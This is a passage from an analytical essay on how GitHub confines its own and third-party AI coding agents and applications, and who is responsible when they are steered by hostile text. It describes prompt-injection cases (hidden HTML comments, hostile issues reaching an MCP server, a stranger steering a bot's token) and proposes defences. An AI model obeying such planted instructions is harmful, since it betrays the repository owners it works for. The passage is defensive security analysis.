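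GitHub treats the person who assigned the task as the initiator, and the agent works under that person's permissions. This makes clear who is responsible for the result, but a stranger may still have written the instructions. GitHub therefore tries to let the initiator see everything the agent will read, and removes hidden characters and HTML comments. Zhade described this safeguard in a post five months before Guan published an attack on Copilot that used an HTML comment. Guan may have tested the attack earlier, but a team should be slow to assume that a documented control works everywhere.

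The product is now called Copilot cloud agent. GitHub's current documentation lists these limits:

- Only people with write access can start the agent, and it never receives comments by anyone else.
- It can push to a single branch, either that of an existing pull request or a new one created for the task.
- It can't approve or merge a pull request, or mark its own as ready for review.
- By default, automated jobs don't run on its code until someone with write access allows them.
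- Its commits name Copilot as the author and the initiator as co-author, and link to a log of the session.

The person who asked Copilot for a pull request can't approve it either. Without this rule, a developer in a project that requires one approval could have Copilot write a change and then approve it themselves, without anyone else looking at the code.

Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com* adds that the agent can access only the repository it is working in. It receives only the GitHub Actions secrets that someone has placed in an environment set up for Copilot. GitHub revokes the agent's token when the session ends.

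These limits hold even if the model follows instructions in a stranger's issue. The agent can write a back door on its own branch but can't put it into the main branch. However, Zhade says that GitHub lets traffic to MCP tools bypass the agent's firewall, as a compromise between security and usability. A team that connects Copilot to an outside tool therefore has to trust that tool with whatever the agent sends it.

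GitHub has also added ways to use Copilot with less human attention. Automations start the cloud agent on a schedule or in response to an event. They ignore events triggered by people without write access unless the team opts in, and the team chooses which tools each automation can use.

Since October 2026, according to GitHub (2026), developers running Copilot on their own machines can choose a mode in which a language model approves requests it classifies as clearly safe. The mode is available in the command-line tool, the Copilot app and the Visual Studio Code editor. This may well be better than relying on a tired user who approves everything, but hostile text might steer the model that decides which requests a person needs to review.

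The ban on approvals applies to the cloud agent. GitHub's *Copilot code review* announcement advertises approvals for the separate reviewing product, so the same limits may not apply to every Copilot product.

### When a vendor runs the model

A vendor with a GitHub App receives an installation token and decides alone what its model may do with it. The vendor can set tight limits. Buildkite's *Check out GitHub code without long-lived credentials on self-hosted agents* describes an automated build service, without a language model, that gives customers' machines a one-hour token to read one repository's code. The app's private key never reaches those machines. But Buildkite chose these limits, and customers have to install its full-access app to use them. GitHub would have allowed a token with broader access, within the app's permissions.

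Other companies' agents can also run under GitHub's control. In February 2026, GitHub made Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex available as coding agents to Copilot Business and Pro customers (GitHub, 2026). When a user or organisation enables one, GitHub installs a GitHub App for it. This looks like any other installation, but the agent runs on GitHub Actions and, according to the documentation, GitHub applies the same protections and limitations to it as to Copilot cloud agent.

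At least one of those protections seems to have arrived later. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (June 2026) extends three checks from Copilot's code to code written by third-party agents: a scan for vulnerable code, a comparison of new dependencies with a database of known problems, and a search for secrets.

| | Copilot cloud agent | Claude and Codex hosted on GitHub | External GitHub App |
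| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can start it | People with write access | The same | Whoever the vendor's code accepts |
| Where it can push | One branch | The same | Wherever its token and the repository's rules allow |
| Can it approve a pull request? | No | No | Yes, with "Pull requests" write |
| Internet access | Through a firewall by default | The same | The vendor decides |
| Checks on new code | Automatic | Automatic | Only those the repository applies to any contribution |
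| What GitHub can record | The session and its actions | The agent's actions | Requests to GitHub |

Most entries for the hosted agents come from GitHub's general statement that they have the same limits, so an administrator with a lot at stake should test the limits that matter.

GitHub's approach to its own agents supports treating external applications as untrusted. GitHub can read these agents' code and inspect their logs, and it still assumes that they will misbehave. It knows less about an outside vendor's agent, so it has less reason to trust one.

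In its own design, GitHub distrusts only the agent and trusts the rest of the application, such as the gateway and the jobs that make the changes. An outside vendor could argue for the same treatment, and its components may be equally good. But GitHub can't check them from outside, and the vendor's filter and model reach GitHub through the same token, so GitHub has the same reason to distrust the whole application as it has to distrust its own agent.

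GitHub could still apply some of these controls to outside vendors. It can't put its container or firewall around a model on someone else's server, but it can limit the requested change no matter where the request comes from. For example, it could offer a token that pushes to only one branch, limit the number of pull requests an app opens in an hour, or hold an app's changes until a maintainer releases them. So far it has worked mainly on the token. Smith (2026) reports in *GitHub Narrows App Permissions to Pull Teams Off Classic PATs* that an October update added narrower permissions for GitHub Apps and made it easier to move users to tokens that expire. The same update relaxed a restriction on installations by repository administrators, which makes narrow permissions more important.

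### What the design costs and what it leaves to the installer

Confinement makes the agents noticeably less useful. The triage agent can't follow a link to an unlisted site, even if the site has the files that reproduce a bug. An agent whose writes wait until it has finished can't open a pull request, see the tests fail and fix the code in the same run. Every run also needs a second model call for the threat check. An agent with no secrets can't log in to a test server unless someone gives it a mediated route.

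Coding agents need compilers, scripts and other programs from the host machine, and many break in a bare container. GitHub therefore exposes parts of the host's file system to the agent, mostly read-only, and hides selected paths by covering them with empty folders. This is more convenient than rebuilding every tool inside the container, but the agent could read a secret in any exposed folder left uncovered.

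The defaults are strict, but a team can loosen most of them. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that the protections don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. A maintainer who gives a workflow direct write access to make it react faster removes the staged writes, even though the product's name and documentation stay the same. Maintainers also choose the minimum level of trust, the allowed domains and the repositories the agent can read.

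An organisation can turn Copilot's firewall on or off for all its repositories, but by default each repository's administrators decide (GitHub, *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). An organisation that relies on the firewall has to enforce it centrally, because otherwise a repository administrator can switch it off to get a build working.

These choices matter less than an outside vendor's, because GitHub and the team can see them. A workflow's settings are in a file that a colleague can review, and a rule can require that review before anyone changes the file. The number of teams that keep the strict defaults is unknown. Rojas notes that GitHub has published no adoption figures for Agentic Workflows since the October release.

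## Who is responsible for distrusting the application

GitHub sets the limits on its own agents and runs the machines that enforce them. With an outside vendor's application, GitHub issues the token, the vendor decides what its model can reach, and whoever installs the application approves the access. After an attack, each of the three can blame something that another controlled.

Responsibility can mean answering for the damage or having to plan for the application's misbehaviour. A contract can settle who answers for the damage, but it does much less to make the repository safe, because the model may still follow a stranger's instructions even if the vendor has promised to be careful.

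### The service, the developer or the installer

One reason to hold the service responsible is that it controls the choices available to everyone else. GitHub decides which permissions exist, which actions each one covers and what a workflow gets by default. It also receives every request to change a repository, so its limits still hold if the vendor and the installer both make mistakes. GitHub comes close to accepting this responsibility when it confines its own agents, but it doesn't accept it for other companies' products. Its best defence is that it doesn't know what a given task needs. For example, a push to the main branch may be an attack on one project but normal practice in another.

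GitHub's Marketplace Developer Agreement (GitHub, 2025) makes developers "solely responsible" for their products and accepts no liability for them. Developers also have to cover GitHub's losses if their product loses or discloses data, while GitHub caps its own liability under the agreement at $500. The technical argument for holding developers responsible is better than the legal one. Only the developer can put a strict filter between the model and the token, keep secrets out of the model's context, or stop loading configuration files from a stranger's branch. CodeRabbit's customers, for example, couldn't have moved RuboCop into an isolated environment. But no developer can guarantee that a model will ignore the next hostile issue, and outsiders can't easily check the precautions a developer claims to take.

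Anthropic leaves much of the work to the installer when it advises maintainers to run its security reviewer only on trusted pull requests. Martin likewise tells GitHub's customers to audit the applications that can reach their repositories. An installer knows things that the service and the vendor don't, such as how much the code is worth and whether the same organisation has a public issue tracker and private repositories. GitLost depended on an organisation's decision to give a public-facing workflow access to private code. However, someone who installs a GitHub App can't refuse individual permissions that the vendor requests, see the model's prompt, or tell when the vendor has changed the prompt or the model.

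| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it can't do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub | Who wrote the text and what the application requests | The permissions on offer, the defaults and the rules for each request | Inspect a hosted vendor's prompt and filters, or know the purpose of a request |
| Developer | The prompt, the model's output and the application's code | The model's tools, the filters and the permissions requested | Guarantee how the model will respond to new text |
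| Installer | The list of permissions and the value of the repositories | Which repositories to include, the branch rules and whether to install at all | Check the vendor's code, or grant less than GitHub's narrowest permission |

The developer has the most influence over how often attacks succeed, while GitHub has the most influence over the maximum damage from a successful attack. Distrusting the application means assuming it is compromised and planning for the worst case, so that duty falls first on GitHub. The developer's duty is to build an application that needs less distrust. The installer can reasonably be held responsible only for the choices that GitHub and the developer made visible.

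*Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), guidance from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, says that many risks need attention during development, while other risks can be influenced only by the organisation operating the model. It defines roles for developers, operators and users, but not for a platform that issues access. It also says that some risk may remain after everyone has applied every countermeasure, partly because of how the models work. That remaining risk is a good reason for a limit that neither the developer nor the operator has to enforce.

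### What GitHub requires of outside developers

The Marketplace is GitHub's shop for outside applications. Its agreement is binding, and it does treat generative AI as a reason for extra duties. The developer of such a product has to:

- test it with various inputs, to make sure that its outputs don't violate the agreement;
- notify users when they are interacting with AI-generated content;
- let users report errors and unwanted outputs to the developer and to GitHub;
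- tell users about appropriate uses, good practice and the product's limitations.

None of these duties mentions prompt injection. A conscientious developer might test with hostile pull requests, since leaking a customer's personal data would breach another part of the agreement. But a developer who tested only ordinary pull requests could plausibly claim to have met the first duty. The agreement lets GitHub test a listing and remove one that adds undue risk to users' data, but doesn't require it to do either.

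The conditions for listing an app on GitHub Marketplace are mostly commercial. According to GitHub's *Requirements for listing an app*, a listing needs a privacy policy, a way to get support, a pricing plan and a description without grammatical errors. GitHub only recommends that developers follow its security practices, which include being able to notify GitHub within 24 hours of a confirmed security incident.

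In October 2020, GitHub told developers that their apps would go through a security review before listing, but its *About marketplace badges* now warns customers that GitHub "does not analyze or inspect third party code". The publisher badge confirms that an organisation has verified its domain and email address and requires two-factor authentication. This helps against a fraudster who imitates a known vendor. Customers couldn't have learned from the badge that CodeRabbit ran one tool outside its isolated environment, and they can't learn from it whether an AI reviewer obeys hidden instructions.

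GitHub's general advice to makers of GitHub Apps is more useful, though it doesn't mention embedded models. It recommends requesting the minimum permissions, limiting each token further, and revoking tokens that an app no longer needs. It also tells developers to use a user access token whenever their app acts for a user, because an installation token might let that user see or do things they shouldn't. This rule guards against confused deputies, but only when the user has signed in to the app. A stranger who opens a pull request usually hasn't, so the reviewing app has no user token to limit it to the stranger's permissions.

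GitHub once had a stricter policy for Copilot Extensions, an AI product that connected outside tools to GitHub's assistant. GitHub (2025) required developers to request only necessary permissions, explain why they needed them, and tell users what an extension could do so that users could supervise it properly. It could also demand proof of compliance. GitHub scheduled the product's deprecation for 10 November 2025, in favour of MCP, a shared specification that anyone can implement. The old policy covered every developer who built for GitHub's platform, but publishing a specification doesn't give anyone the power to audit the developers who use it.

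### What the token standards cover

*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, sets out OAuth's current security advice. The IETF, which develops internet standards, published it as RFC 9700 in January 2025. It states that a token's privileges SHOULD be the minimum for the particular application or use case. In IETF documents, a capitalised SHOULD, unlike a MUST, allows exceptions for good reasons. The token should also be limited to certain resources and actions, and the server that holds the resources is obliged to check every request against those limits.

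GitHub's tokens do much of this, but GitHub offers none limited to commenting on a single pull request. The OAuth standard doesn't prevent narrower permissions, since the RFC refers developers to an extension that can describe permitted actions in more detail than scopes allow.

The RFC lists five kinds of attacker, including people who run malicious applications, people who control the network, and people who obtain a token or intercept part of the exchange that produces one. The list does not include a legitimate application that follows instructions in a stranger's text. In that case the stranger never obtains the token, and the application presents it correctly to the right server, so most of the RFC's protections do not detect the attack.

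A critic of GitHub could cite the RFC's broader requirement that implementers take into account all the types of attacker present in their environment. GitHub knows that people post hostile issues, so this could be read as already requiring it to plan for prompt injection. But the RFC doesn't specify what would count as adequate planning, so the requirement is a weak basis for accusing GitHub of breaking the standard.

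MCP's rules prevent a different kind of confusion, in which one service accepts a token meant for another. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server MUST reject a token that wasn't issued for it, and MUST NOT pass its client's token on to another service. If an assistant calls an MCP server that in turn calls GitHub, the server needs a separate token for GitHub.

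The same document has a section on confused deputies, but it describes attackers who use stolen authorisation codes to get tokens without the user's consent. The remedy is for certain servers to ask for consent for each new client. This would not have stopped Invariant's attack on GitHub's MCP server, because the user had knowingly connected the assistant.

These requirements also apply only to implementations that adopt them. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), authorisation is optional, and servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate over standard input and output should not follow this part of the specification. New versions also take time to spread. In January 2026, Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026) described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November 2025 version.

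Developers object that the rules leave out a difficult step. In *MCP's Identity Crisis*, peteski22 (2025) complains that the June 2025 version forbids passing tokens on but provides no standard way for a server to authenticate to the service behind it. As a result, even official implementations can't follow the recommended practice. A developer may then be tempted to store a personal access token, which can grant more access and last longer than the token the rule was meant to protect.

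The latest version, from July 2026, doesn't change this approach. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, examines its six changes to authorisation and finds that none introduces a fundamentally new concept. One clarifies that when an agent needs more access partway through a task, the client should keep the scopes it had already requested. This spares the user repeated approvals during long tasks, but an agent's access also tends to grow as it works, whereas the low-water-mark rule would reduce it as the agent reads more text by strangers.

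### Advice written for agents

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, treats agents as a special case. In December 2025 it released the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, to which more than 100 experts and practitioners contributed (OWASP, 2025). The list is guidance, and OWASP does not require vendors to follow it.

The first category in OWASP's list of AI agent risks, agent goal hijack, covers malicious content that changes what an agent is trying to do, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. The second covers agents that misuse legitimate tools, and the third covers the abuse of identities and privileges, which includes confused deputies according to Auth0's *How to fix five critical AI agent security risks*. An incident in which a stranger gets a triage bot to push code with the bot's own token would fit all three categories,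 so the list is better for checking that a team has considered a risk than for deciding who was at fault.

OWASP puts the GitHub MCP attack under a fourth category, the supply chain, which covers compromised tools and components. That suggests a fault in something the user installed, but Invariant found no flaw in the MCP server's code, and the hostile text was in an ordinary GitHub issue. Goal hijack seems a better description, and it draws attention to what the agent could read and do in one session.

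OWASP also recommends "least agency", which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* explains as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. This adds to least privilege because agents with the same permissions can have different autonomy. For example, two review agents may both be allowed to comment, but one posts immediately while the other waits for a maintainer. A service can partly enforce least agency by holding an application's changes until someone releases them.

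In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. It invited comments on several subjects, including prompt injection. The paper imposes no duties on repository services.

### How other services restrict applications

Google relies partly on outside assessors. An application that requests restricted scopes, such as permission to read a user's Gmail, and handles the data on its own servers must pass a security assessment every year. Such an assessment might have found the tool that CodeRabbit ran without isolation. But it focuses on conventional weaknesses, so passing it is poor evidence that a hostile email can't manipulate the application's model. An annual assessment will also miss some models if the vendor changes them every few months.

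In May 2025 Slack, the workplace messaging service, changed its terms to stop developers from exporting messages in bulk through its API or using them to train large language models. The change protects customers against a vendor that wants to keep their conversations. It does little about prompt injection, because an application can still show a model a message that may contain an instruction, as long as it doesn't train the model on it.

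In September 2025, shortly after the Drift theft, Salesforce began blocking most users from authorising connected apps that their organisation hadn't installed. This makes it harder to trick an employee into connecting a malicious app, but it wouldn't stop an intruder with tokens stolen from an approved vendor, or a stranger who steers an approved application.

All three rules help protect against a malicious or careless vendor, but none considers who wrote the text that a model has read. GitHub has this information but mostly doesn't use it when an outside application makes a request.

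### Telling installers about the model

The easiest measure would be to require vendors to disclose a built-in language model on the screen where the person installing the application approves its access. The Marketplace agreement already requires a notice about AI-generated content, but a notice below a finished review appears too late to affect the decision to install.

A bare label would soon be useless, since so many applications now contain a model. Four answers would help an installer more:

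- Does the model read text by people who can't write to the repository?
- Which actions can its output cause without a person's approval?
- Can it read private code or credentials while handling that text?
- Does it load instructions from an unmerged branch?

Each vendor would have to fill in a short form and keep it up to date. The vendors of the label bot and the shell bot would give very different answers, although the bots' tokens may be identical. Developers could fairly object that a warning would put customers off honest vendors, while dishonest ones would leave the form blank. GitHub can't verify most of the answers, so it should use them to inform installers and never to justify wider access. A false answer would at least give GitHub a clear reason to remove the listing.

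### Starting with read access

A person installing an app currently has to accept the vendor's whole list of permissions or go without the app. GitHub could instead install every app with read access only and let that person switch on each type of write access. Defaults have a large effect when most people never change them, as the old write-access default for workflows showed.

Developers would have to support customers who had enabled different combinations of permissions. A coding agent that can't open a pull request may look broken, and customers would complain to the vendor. But GitHub already advises developers to keep their apps working for customers who haven't yet accepted new permissions, so careful vendors have some of the necessary code. The harder objection is that customers may enable every permission. Making write access to code a separate choice would still have helped CodeRabbit's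 more cautious customers, who had no way to refuse it.

Read-only access doesn't prevent theft, because the application can still send private code to its own server.

### Approving the writes that matter

GitHub could hold certain actions by outside applications until a maintainer approves them. The obvious candidates are merges, pushes to the main branch, new releases, and changes to workflow files or repository settings. A public comment by an application that has read private code should also need approval.

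Approvals take less of a maintainer's time if the list of changes that require them is short. Suppose an agent makes 60 changes a day and a maintainer needs 20 seconds to check each one. Approving all of them takes 20 minutes, but if only three are consequential, approving those takes one minute, and the maintainer is more likely to read them. Each request should also identify any outsider text that the application fetched beforehand, because a maintainer who sees only a plausible change may not think to look for a hostile issue behind it.

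Vendors will object that customers pay for automation so that it can run without a person present. An agent that repairs a failed release at night would have to wait until someone was available in the morning. Some projects may prefer the risk to the delay, and an owner should be able to exempt a repository whose failure would hurt nobody else. The exemption is harder to defend for a package that thousands of other projects install, because the owner would be accepting the risk on their behalf.

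### Tokens that narrow

The measure closest to the theory is a token that loses permissions once the application has received text written by an outsider. GitHub knows the role of each text's author and delivers much of the text the application reads, so it could apply a rough version of Biba's low-water mark without inspecting the model.

Removing permissions when the application fetches an issue would leave gaps. GitHub can send the issue's title and body when it notifies the application of the issue, before the application fetches it. Anyone can read a public pull request without a token. And an application that has its private key can request a new token while the stranger's text is still in the model's context.

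A better design would tie the token to the task:

1. A stranger opens an issue, and GitHub sends the application a notice with a token for that issue.
2. Because the author can't write to the repository, the token allows only what the team has chosen for outsiders' issues, such as setting one of five labels and posting one comment.
3. If the application tries to do more, GitHub refuses or asks a maintainer.
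4. The token expires when the task ends, and text from that task doesn't carry over to the next.

GitHub can enforce the second and third steps. The fourth depends partly on the vendor, which has to clear the model's context and keep the private key where the model can't reach it. Such a token therefore protects well against a stranger who has steered an honest vendor's model, but poorly against a malicious vendor or an intruder with the key, unless GitHub also stops the application from getting a broader token another way.

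The change would burden developers. GitHub currently tells them to store tokens and reuse them until they expire, because this makes applications faster. With a token for each task, a bot that sorts 500 issues would need 500 tokens. It also couldn't use what it learned from one stranger's report while handling another, though this is useful when several people report the same bug. Some tasks don't fit this scheme at all. For example, an agent that writes a fix from a stranger's bug report needs to push code after reading the report. GitHub could let that agent push to a new branch and open a pull request, as it does with Copilot.

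### Could GitHub favour its own agents?

Each of these measures would give GitHub more control over companies that compete with it. GitHub sells Copilot code review, which does the same job as CodeRabbit. The Marketplace agreement allows GitHub to build competing products, gives it "sole and absolute discretion" over listings, and forbids developers to interfere with its security controls. GitHub keeps 5% of outside vendors' Marketplace sales revenue and bars listings that actively persuade users away from GitHub.

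If customers had to approve each change an outside reviewer made while Copilot worked without interruption, some would switch to Copilot even if it was no safer. Slack's 2025 terms raise the same suspicion, because they made work harder for companies such as Glean, whose search product indexes customers' messages, while Slack offers its own AI search. Such rules can still protect customers, even when they also help the company that wrote them.

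GitHub has a technical reason to treat its own agents differently, because it controls their containers and can check their output before anything changes. A vendor that accepts the same confinement could get the same treatment, as Anthropic and OpenAI have for the agents they run on GitHub. But an independent vendor would have to move its product onto a competitor's machines, where the competitor sets the prices and can observe how the product works.

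A fairer rule would depend on what an application reads and what it can change, regardless of who made it. If an outside reviewer's approval can't count towards a merge, Copilot's shouldn't either. GitHub could also publish its criteria and its reasons for refusing a vendor. The Marketplace agreement lets a developer appeal against a takedown, but the appeal goes to GitHub.

Basing the rule on behaviour would also answer the complaint that special rules for language models are both too broad and too narrow. Such rules would burden the label bot, which can do almost nothing, and would have missed CodeRabbit's RuboCop, which ran a stranger's program without using a model. Both tools read text that outsiders can write, but only RuboCop could do much harm with it.
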